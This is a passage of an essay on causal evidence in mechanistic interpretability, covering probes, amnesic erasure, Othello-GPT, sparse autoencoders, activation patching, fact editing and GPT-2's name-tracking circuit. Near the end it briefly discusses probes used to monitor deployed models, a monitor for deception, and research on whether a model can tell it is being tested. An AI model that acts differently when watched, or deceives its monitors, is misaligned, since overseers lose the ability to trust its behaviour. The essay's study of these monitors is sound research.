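Suppose X affects Y through two components, A and B, which are arranged either in series, so that A acts only through B, or in parallel, so that they work independently and Y needs both. When X is 1, Y is 1 in both arrangements. If a researcher keeps X at 1 and sets either A or B to 0, Y falls to 0 in both, so each component has a natural indirect effect of 1 in both. To tell the arrangements apart, the researcher can set A to 0 and measure B, which falls to 0 in series and stays at 1 in parallel. The evidence for how the mediators are connected therefore comes from the same kind of causal experiment, with B as the outcome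 instead of Y.

A list of mediators also leaves out whatever stays constant. An attention head's weights, the numbers fixed by training, determine what the head does with the information it receives. But they are the same for every sentence, so they can't pass on a sentence's influence and are not mediators. Similarly, the structure and electric charge of a receptor in the neuron explain why neurotransmitter binds to it, and that structure is there before any signal arrives. In Pearl's equations, such facts are part of the functions f, not the variables. A weight is closer to a moderator, in Baron and Kenny's sense, than to a mediator.

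Craver's mutual manipulability test gives odd results on a neural network. Changing the input sentence changes nearly every activation, and changing nearly any activation changes the output scores at least slightly, so almost every activation passes. No weight passes, because running the network on the task doesn't change its weights. Craver offered the test only as a sufficient condition for relevance, so failing it doesn't prove that a part is irrelevant. But with these results, the test does little to help a researcher decide what to include in an explanation.

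### Which parts, and how much detail?

The new mechanists agree that a good explanation divides a system into the right parts at the right level. Franklin-Hall argues that they have never said how to identify those parts or that level, and that their criteria don't exclude explanations that anyone would reject.

One of her examples divides the neuron into four chunks, each a quarter of its length. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the next, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitter. This description is true, and the connections are causal. The chunks also pass Craver's test, because altering any of them can change what the neuron does, and activating the neuron changes all of them.

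Franklin-Hall examines Craver's further requirements for genuine parts. Scientists should be able to detect a part with several independent devices, but instruments measure properties such as density and do not show where one part ends and the next begins. A part should also exist in normal conditions, and manipulating it should affect other things. The chunks meet both requirements. A part should have a stable set of properties, and the chunks are stable in the respects that matter for signalling for as long as the signalling is. Demanding the greatest possible stability would favour atoms and physical laws, but biologists do not explain neurons that way. Defining the right parts as those that scientists recognise would describe what scientists do without explaining why it is right.

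Her complaint about levels is similar. Many mechanists want explanations to go one level down, from the neuron to its channels and membranes, but not all the way to atoms. But to say what "one level down" means, they need to know which parts are genuine. They also need a reason to stop there, because if describing the neuron's parts improves the explanation, describing the channels' parts should improve it further.

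The objection also applies to neural networks. Suppose we divide GPT-2 small's 12 layers into four blocks of three. The input sentence affects every block, and replacing any block's output can change the answer. The statement "The first block transforms the vectors and passes them to the second" is true and causal, but almost useless. At the other extreme, a complete list of the network's multiplications and additions would leave nothing out, but no one could follow it.

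Woodward's theory gives a reason to prefer heads to blocks. An explanation in terms of heads can answer questions that one in terms of blocks cannot, such as what would happen if a certain head stopped attending to the second "John". But the list of arithmetic steps answers even more questions, so the theory does not by itself give a reason to stop at heads. Where to stop seems to depend on the purpose of the explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defends this position. It rejects the idea that each network has one true decomposition and describes mechanisms as nested, with the parts at one level having mechanisms of their own. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need a different decomposition from someone who wants to detect deception.

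A single feature in one sparse autoencoder may become several narrower features in another, depending on the experimenter's choices. Researchers often take this splitting as a sign that they have not yet found the real features. If no level of detail is privileged, the splitting may be no more troubling than biologists being able to describe both a cell and its molecules.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also hold that the best explanation depends on how much precision the user needs and how they measure it. A safety guarantee may require much finer detail than a rough method of steering a model.

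This only partly answers Franklin-Hall. The network alone still does not determine the right parts, and researchers must state their purpose before anyone can judge their choice. But an explanation that treats a vibrating membrane, or an activation that merely accompanies the answer, as a causal step is still unacceptable, because it makes false predictions about interventions at any level of detail. Causal abstraction, a formal method for checking whether a simple algorithm and a network respond alike to matching interventions, specifies more exactly when leaving out detail is legitimate.

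### What "mechanistic" means for networks

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks in this way call their field mechanistic interpretability, but they disagree about what "mechanistic" requires. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word. In a narrow technical sense, it covers research that discovers causal mechanisms behind all or part of the change from input to output, at the level of the network's intermediate representations. In a broad technical sense, it covers any description of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One covers all research on interpreting AI models, and the other covers work from a particular community of researchers, so a study can be called mechanistic because of who wrote it.

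Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe a stricter standard, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Some causal interpretability researchers favour this standard, but most early work in the field does not meet it. Their example is a network that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier "A" and attend to the letter that followed it. This is a causal finding about part of the process. A complete explanation would also cover how the network recognises the repeating pattern and how it uses the heads' output to make a prediction.

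Mueller and colleagues equate mechanistic interpretability with extracting causal graphs that show how a model's intermediate computations mediate its outputs. This is close to the view that mechanisms are webs of mediators, although they add that identifying influential components is not enough for mechanistic understanding. Their formal definition is much wider and covers any work that aims to understand, explain or modify a network's behaviour by studying its internal components. It therefore includes sparse autoencoders, which they classify as correlational.

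Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition requires an explanation to concern the network itself rather than the larger software system around it, refer to real things rather than convenient fictions, trace a continuous causal process, and be falsifiable. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and it has explanatory faithfulness if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's activations. The rule about dropping repeated names might be behaviourally faithful but lack explanatory faithfulness.

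Applied to three findings about GPT-2 small from the same task, these definitions give different verdicts:

| What the definition requires | Feature 17,491 predicts failure | Replacing four heads reverses the answer | The proposed explanation with 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any description of the internals | Mechanistic | Mechanistic | Mechanistic |
| A causal mechanism for at least part of the process | Not mechanistic | Mechanistic, for one part | Mechanistic |
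| A complete causal path from input to output | Not mechanistic | Not mechanistic | Only if no step is missing |
| A complete path whose steps match the network's activations | Not mechanistic | Not mechanistic | Only if the activations match at every layer |

Readers can tell little about the evidence for a result called "mechanistic" unless the writer says which standard applies. Philosophers can help with such ambiguities. Williams and colleagues give another example, the word "feature", which researchers use both for something inside a network, such as a direction in activation space, and for the property of the input that it supposedly represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. For feature 17,491, the vehicle was a pattern of activation that anyone could measure exactly, but the content, cryptographic keys, was only a guess generated by an automatic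 tool.

Williams and colleagues also object to a sharp contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms. A network's responses to unusual inputs and its patterns of error can show which algorithms it might be using before anyone examines its components. For example, adding a sentence about Mary made GPT-2 small favour "John" far more often. This evidence is purely behavioural, but any proposed mechanism has to account for it.

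## What do associations inside a network show, and when are they enough?

To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", a language model needs some trace of the fact that "keys" is plural. Researchers usually begin by looking for activations that correlate with such a fact. These correlations are easy to collect, and they became the main evidence about what large language models had learned when those models appeared around 2018. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers often did not use interventions to check the claims they based on this evidence.

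### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To probe for grammatical number, a researcher runs the network on many sentences, records the activations at each subject noun in a chosen layer, and labels each noun singular or plural. The network itself does not change. The simplest probe is linear and computes

P(singular) = σ(θ · r + b)

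where r is the vector of activations, θ is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b until the predictions fit the labels, and the researcher then measures accuracy on new sentences. If 70% of the nouns are singular, a probe that always answers "singular" scores 70%, so accuracy means something only relative to a baseline.

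Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, probed BERT, a 12-layer transformer that fills in hidden words using the words on both sides. They hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and tested whether BERT preferred the form that agrees with the subject. In every layer, a linear probe could extract nearly all the information about number at the nouns' positions. At the hidden verb's position, it could extract none at first, because the same marker replaces every hidden verb. The amount rose through the first seven layers, until the probe could extract nearly all of it.

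A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from a network's activations, but this doesn't show that the network uses the property. Lasri and colleagues cite a proof that, under a weak assumption, a language model's activations contain as much information as the original sentence. The activations would then also contain everything that follows from the sentence, including facts the network doesn't use. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on how easily that kind of probe can extract the property.

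### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of reading out information already present in the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check. Hewitt and Liang probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech. For comparison, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so that "keys" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag.

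A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The larger probe's accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe predicts the random tags almost as well. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units reduced its score on the random tags to 80.6% and its score on the real tags only slightly, to 97.2%.

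Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse a conclusion about which one represents parts of speech better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may just make the word easier to recognise, and a probe can usually guess the part of speech from the word.

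Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task is unlike a real linguistic task because the best possible strategy for it is pure memorisation. The random tag for "love", for example, never varies, even though the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. High accuracy on random tags shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it learned the real tags that way.

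### Decodable but unused

Even a perfectly controlled probe leaves open whether the network uses what the probe found. In "The keys to the cabinet are", information about number starts at the noun and can then travel by two routes:

early layers at "keys" → late layers at "keys"
early layers at "keys" → position of the verb → "are"

The early activations are a confounder. They affect both the late activations at "keys" and the choice of verb, so the two will correlate even if those late activations have no influence on the verb. In that case, a probe of those late activations would still be accurate, and its predictions would still match the network's choices.

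This seems to be what happens in BERT. Lasri and colleagues trained a linear probe and then erased the direction it relied on, by removing from each activation vector its component along θ:

r′ = r − (θ · r / ‖θ‖²) θ

Lasri and colleagues trained a linear probe to find grammatical number, erased the direction it used, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe could find the property. Erasing number at the noun impaired agreement only in the first eight layers, although the original probe had worked in all twelve. Erasing it at the verb's position impaired agreement only after the ninth layer, by which point the information had moved from the noun. When they stopped the verb's position from attending to the noun, accuracy fell by only about 10%. When they stopped every position from attending to the noun, it fell by up to 40%. Much of the information therefore travels through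 other words in the sentence.

Lasri and colleagues also found that the effect on agreement depended on which direction they erased. Directions from probes trained on verbs predicted the verbs' grammatical number very well, but erasing those directions at the noun did not impair agreement. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the network uses it, and spurious if it only allows an outside classifier to extract the property.

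On Pearl's ladder, an associational claim about "the keys are" requires only recorded runs in which some activation predicts that the noun is plural or that the network chooses "are". An interventional claim requires changing that activation in many sentences and measuring how often the network switches to "is". A counterfactual claim is that, in a single run where the network chose "are", it might have chosen "is" if it had represented "keys" as singular. To test this, as with John's repeated name, the researcher must first find the activations that represent whether the noun is singular or plural, and say what else to hold fixed.

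### Removing a decoded property

The erasure procedure comes from an earlier experiment, *Amnesic Probing*, in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed six linguistic properties from BERT's activations just before it predicts a word. In the main version, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy began at 94%. Any damage to the activations might lower accuracy, so the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison.

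| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (such as subject or object) | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity (such as person or place) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
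| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing that information did no harm. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at this point. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample. Only phrase-boundary information could be removed without harm. Removing part-of-speech information had large effects, although Joshi and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that it hardly affected BERT.

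Another reason to doubt the size of the largest effects is that Elazar and colleagues had to erase 738 of the 768 dimensions to remove grammatical relations, which left only 30. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment on three of the properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for grammatical relations and for the 45 parts of speech, so those results were not evidence that BERT uses either property.

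LEACE, a more precise method, removes all linear information about a property while erasing far fewer directions, 45 for the 45 parts of speech. Removing grammatical relations with LEACE lowered accuracy to 86.8%, removing the 45 parts of speech lowered it to 71.0%, and removing the 12 lowered it to 90.2%. Removing as many random directions left accuracy near 94%. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the first experiment suggested. Both methods remove only what a linear probe could find, so the network might still use a property in some other form even if removing it has no effect.

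### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games written as lists of moves. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves. It might have been tracking the state of the board, or it might have learned a large collection of patterns in the lists.

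They trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares in the best layer, against 26.2% for the random network. The comparison with random weights makes it unlikely that the hidden-layer probes were computing the board state themselves.

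Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe decoded a different disc on one square, repeated this in the later layers, and let the network predict the next move. If the network uses the board that the probe decodes, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. In 1,000 test positions, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

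This result is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. The probe was trained only to predict the state of the board, so its training did not guarantee that editing activations to change its prediction would also produce the right moves. The impossible positions also make it hard to attribute the result to memorised sequences. The experiment does not show how Othello-GPT works out the board from the moves, or how it uses the board to predict a legal move.

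Li and colleagues' conclusion that the network represents the board nonlinearly depended on labelling discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, which makes black and white hard for a linear probe to separate. With the new labels, the representation is linear, and simple vector arithmetic was enough to change the network's moves. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong property. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all learned similar board features.

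### Sparse autoencoders and automatic labels

A probe can find only properties that someone has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They rest on the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in activation space, with only a few present at a time. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

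where each d is a learned direction and each z is the strength of that feature on the current input, usually zero. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the z values. Some versions drop the penalty and simply limit how many features can be active. The number of features is typically many times the number of dimensions. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728. Nothing in this objective refers to what the network does next, so the features summarise patterns in the activations and may or may not be variables that the network uses.

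People cannot label this many features by hand, so researchers give a language model passages in which a feature is strongly active and ask it for a short description. To score the description, they show it to a language model with other passages in which certain words are marked, and ask whether the marked words in each passage are the ones that activate the feature. If the description helps the model answer correctly, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

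Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this procedure on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar size. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomised models, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for the original and randomised models. Scores fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a word received a new random input vector.

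The likely reason is that a random network still responds differently to different words. A feature that is active only on the word "keys" is easy to describe and gets a high score, whether or not the network has learned anything about keys. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but not in the randomised models. They claim only that a high average score does not show that sparse autoencoders have found something in a trained network, not that they find nothing there.

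Other tests do separate the two. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) found that autoencoders trained on a real model were clearly better than those trained on a random one at isolating properties that people had labelled in advance, but had only slightly higher interpretability scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) also scored descriptions by whether they fit the change in output when a researcher alters the feature. Random features had effects that nobody could interpret, even in late layers.

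Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones autoencoders recovered. Under realistic conditions, where some directions occur much more often than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the directions, although their approximations accounted for about 71% of the variance. With activations from real language models, the researchers fixed part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model's output. They did learn something, since most of their parts were free to adapt. But they did about as well as fully trained ones on the editing test, so a good score on it is not enough to show that the learned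 directions are the ones the network uses.

### Claims that outrun the evidence

Joshi and colleagues compare what researchers often claim on the basis of such methods with what the evidence supports:

| Evidence | Common claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts a property from activations | The model represents the property and computes with it | A classifier can extract the property |
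| A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations from a few features at a time | The features are the model's own concepts | The features are one economical description of the activations |
| An automatic label predicts when a feature is active | The feature stands for the concept in the label | The label helps to predict which new texts activate the feature |

One study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of them, the wording could imply a higher rung of Pearl's ladder than the method supports. About 12% of the claims were two rungs too high, typically claims that a model "encodes" something, based on evidence from a probe.

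These figures depend on how one reads a few common words. Joshi and colleagues treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but many researchers use it to mean only "is decodable from". When they excused phrases that may be mere convention, the share fell to 47.0%. Language models did the classification and agreed with one another only moderately. The study measures the wording of papers, so a finding it classes as loosely worded can still be correct.

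### When a correlation is enough

A falling barometer is a good reason to take an umbrella, although it does not cause the rain. Similarly, someone who wants a warning before a model fails needs to know how likely failure is given the activations, which is a first-rung question. Feature 17,491 could have been used to predict failures in the sentences where Moghadasi and Ghaderi found it, even though removing it repaired almost nothing. Joshi and colleagues single out the careful wording of a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes that monitor a language model in commercial use. The paper presents the probes as promising monitors, reports that they can fail to generalise, and makes no claim about how the model works.

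A correlation of this kind is reliable only while the conditions that produced it last. For example, a researcher might train a probe on short sentences such as "The keys are" to detect whether the subject is singular or plural. In these sentences the subject is always the noun nearest the verb, so a probe that detects the number of the nearest noun will score as well as one that detects the number of the subject. But the nearest-noun probe will wrongly output "singular" for "The keys to the cabinet are". Collecting more short sentences would not have revealed this problem. Retraining the network can also break the correlation, because the property may then be encoded in different activations.

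In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that interpretability should be judged mainly by its usefulness. The team reported that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and which should indicate progress towards the real goal. Nanda recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only if those fail. Nanda still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check whether it found anything.

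Part of the case for simple methods is that more complex ones have been disappointing. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Simple methods have also done well in practice. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's research on whether its Claude Sonnet model can tell that it is being tested. In that research, steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations, worked better than more complex methods.

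Pragmatic interpretability is now an established position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of six orientations in the field, alongside the aim of complete mechanistic understanding. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before those theories existed, so demanding a measurable benefit early may exclude the most important discoveries.

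Joshi and colleagues make a different objection. They accept that a method may be useful without a causal account, and that this may be enough for exploratory work. But they argue that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, so the task has to rule out other explanations of the success under which the method would later fail. The short sentences about keys don't rule these out, because the subject is also the nearest noun. Joshi and colleagues cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features that failed on new kinds of data, and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. They recommend stating in advance which variations in the data a method depends on, so that researchers know what to check before using it elsewhere.

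A pragmatist could answer that researchers should improve the proxy task by adding sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are". This works whenever researchers can collect examples of the new conditions, and it may take less effort than a causal analysis. It helps less with a monitor for deception, which may have to work on a more capable model and on forms of deception that nobody has recorded yet. Researchers cannot measure accuracy on examples they do not have, so they need another reason to expect the correlation to hold, such as evidence that the monitored activations help to produce the deception.

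## How do researchers find the components that produce a behaviour?

Researchers have to intervene on a network's activations to find out whether it uses the information a probe can read from them. Their main tool is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another and measures the change in output.

### Activation patching step by step

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the clean prompt. For a corrupted prompt, change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The two sentences have the same length, so each position in one matches a position in the other. To test a single attention head, a researcher does the following:

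1. Run the network on both prompts and store (or "cache") all the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the chosen head's output with its stored output from the corrupted prompt.
3. Let all later components compute as usual from what they now receive.
4. Compare the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", with its value in the ordinary clean run.

Suppose the difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and the patch lowers it from 3.5 to 1.4. The head's effect is 2.1, or 30% of the gap of 7 between the two prompts. Repeating this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small shows which ones matter for this pair of prompts.

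Researchers call this version noising, because it puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and measures how much of the right answer comes back. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that these are estimates of two different quantities from mediation analysis. If Y(x, M(x′)) is the logit difference when the input is x and the component has the value it takes on x′, then:

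| | Prompt | Patched activation | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Clean | Corrupted | NIE = Y(clean, M(clean)) − Y(clean, M(corrupted)) |
| Denoising | Corrupted | Clean | PIE = Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(corrupted, M(corrupted)) |

Noising is now the usual choice. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), noising tests which activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests which are sufficient to restore it. If either of two heads could supply the answer alone, corrupting one would change nothing, but restoring one would bring the answer back.

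In the drug trial, nobody could observe Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but sleeps as they would have without it. In a network, researchers can observe the same quantity in a single run by using the clean prompt as input and giving the chosen component its activation from the corrupted prompt. They can set the input and the mediator separately, so they don't need the cross-world assumption. A hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome doesn't bias the result either, because the overwritten activation no longer depends on any of its usual causes.

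### What to put in a component's place

Noising is also called resample ablation, because the replacement comes from another real input. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to an average over many inputs. Neither needs a matching prompt, but both can produce activations that never occur in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying the models that score other models' answers, warns that zero ablation does this by construction. Even a real activation from another input may be unusual when combined with the rest of the clean run.

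The replacement also determines which information the experiment removes. If the corrupted sentence changes only who does the giving, some name still occurs twice. A head that only detects whether a name is repeated would produce the same output on both sentences, so patching it would have no effect. If the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names, no name is repeated, and the same head may be important.

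*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that conclusions can depend on the corruption method or the output measure. It recommends corrupting prompts by swapping words for similar ones, and gives tentative evidence that some other methods make models behave abnormally. A statement such as "this head matters for the task" is therefore incomplete without the prompts, the replacement and the measure.

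### Patching a single connection

Overwriting a head's output affects every later component that takes it as input. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. To test whether head A influences head B, they first run the original sentence and an altered one, and store the activations. In a third run, on the original sentence, they replace A's output with its output from the altered sentence, hold every other head at its original output, and record the input B would receive. In a fourth run, on the original sentence, they change only B's input to the recorded value and recompute everything after B.

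In the third run, the other heads stay fixed but the feedforward layers can change, so the measured effect of A on B includes influence through the feedforward layers but not through other heads. The receiver can also be the final residual stream, in which case the experiment measures A's direct effect on the output scores.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Mueller and colleagues credit *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) with popularising causal methods for this kind of research. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues examined how language models associate professions with men or women. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Changing "nurse" to "man" therefore made the ratio more than 90 times as high.

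To find out which neurons carried this effect, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave selected neurons the values they would have had with "man". This measures the PIE, which they call the natural indirect effect. The neurons with the strongest effects were in the first layer and in the word embeddings, which are the vectors that enter that layer.

They studied attention with longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and patched the attention weights, which determine how much each head takes from each word. In GPT-2 small, patching ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144. The first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

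The ten heads don't necessarily account for the whole bias, because their effect was compared only with the combined effect of all the attention weights. Many of the other heads reduced that combined effect, so leaving them out made it easier for a small group to match the total. Vig and colleagues also found that the sum of the heads' separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect. Testing heads one at a time was therefore a reasonable approximation for these sentences, perhaps because the two versions of each sentence differed by a single pronoun.

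### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used denoising, which they called causal tracing, to study how GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The model has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They ran the sentence normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". In further runs they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to its value from the normal run.

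Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. States near the end of the sentence also had large effects, as one would expect just before the prediction, but the effect at the subject's name was a surprise. At that position, restoring the output of feedforward layers recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention only 1.6. (The researchers restored several neighbouring layers at once in these experiments.)

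Meng and colleagues then restored early states while holding the feedforward outputs at the same position at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so their influence seems to pass through the feedforward layers above them. They proposed that feedforward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

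Their next experiment changed the network's weights. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats one weight matrix W in a feedforward layer as a memory that turns a key, a vector k for the subject, into a value, a vector v for what the model knows about it. ROME first searches for a value v* that would make the model answer "Paris", and then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where Λ is proportional to v* − Wk, the gap between the desired value and the present one. This makes Ŵk equal to v*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, keeps the disturbance to other keys small. In a test on 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took the success of such edits as confirmation that middle feedforward layers store facts.

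### The best place to edit a fact

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts and GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and how much a ROME edit at the same layer raised the probability of a new, false answer.

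At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success and another model. They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or forcing the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Tracing helped most with forcing the right answer, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

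Given these results, a large tracing effect at a layer is not a reason to edit that layer, and a successful edit is not evidence that the layer stored the fact. Hase and colleagues note that the results do not refute the finding that, in the unedited model, states at the subject's last token carry information about the fact. They suggest that because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. The success of edits at many layers is compatible with that conjecture, but it can't show which layer the model was using.

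Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a starker example, in which editing random attention heads made a language model as truthful as editing heads selected by probes. An earlier method had used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 heads and added a vector to their outputs. This worked at the selected heads and hardly at all at random ones, which seemed to locate truthfulness in the selected heads. The difference disappeared when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, and random sets did about as well as training across the whole model. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked just as well, though none of the five had stood out in the probing.

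A trained edit can add information that the network never computed at that point, so it mainly shows what the rest of the network will respond to. Patching can insert only activations that the network produced on some input, which makes it better evidence about normal operation. However, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing, a form of patching, placed the network's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the sentence.

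The relation between tracing and editing also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in hidden words. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested.

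### The circuit for indirect object identification

Causal tracing identifies important places in a network, while a circuit is a subset of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, for completing the sentence about Mary and John. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, both counted from zero.

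| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
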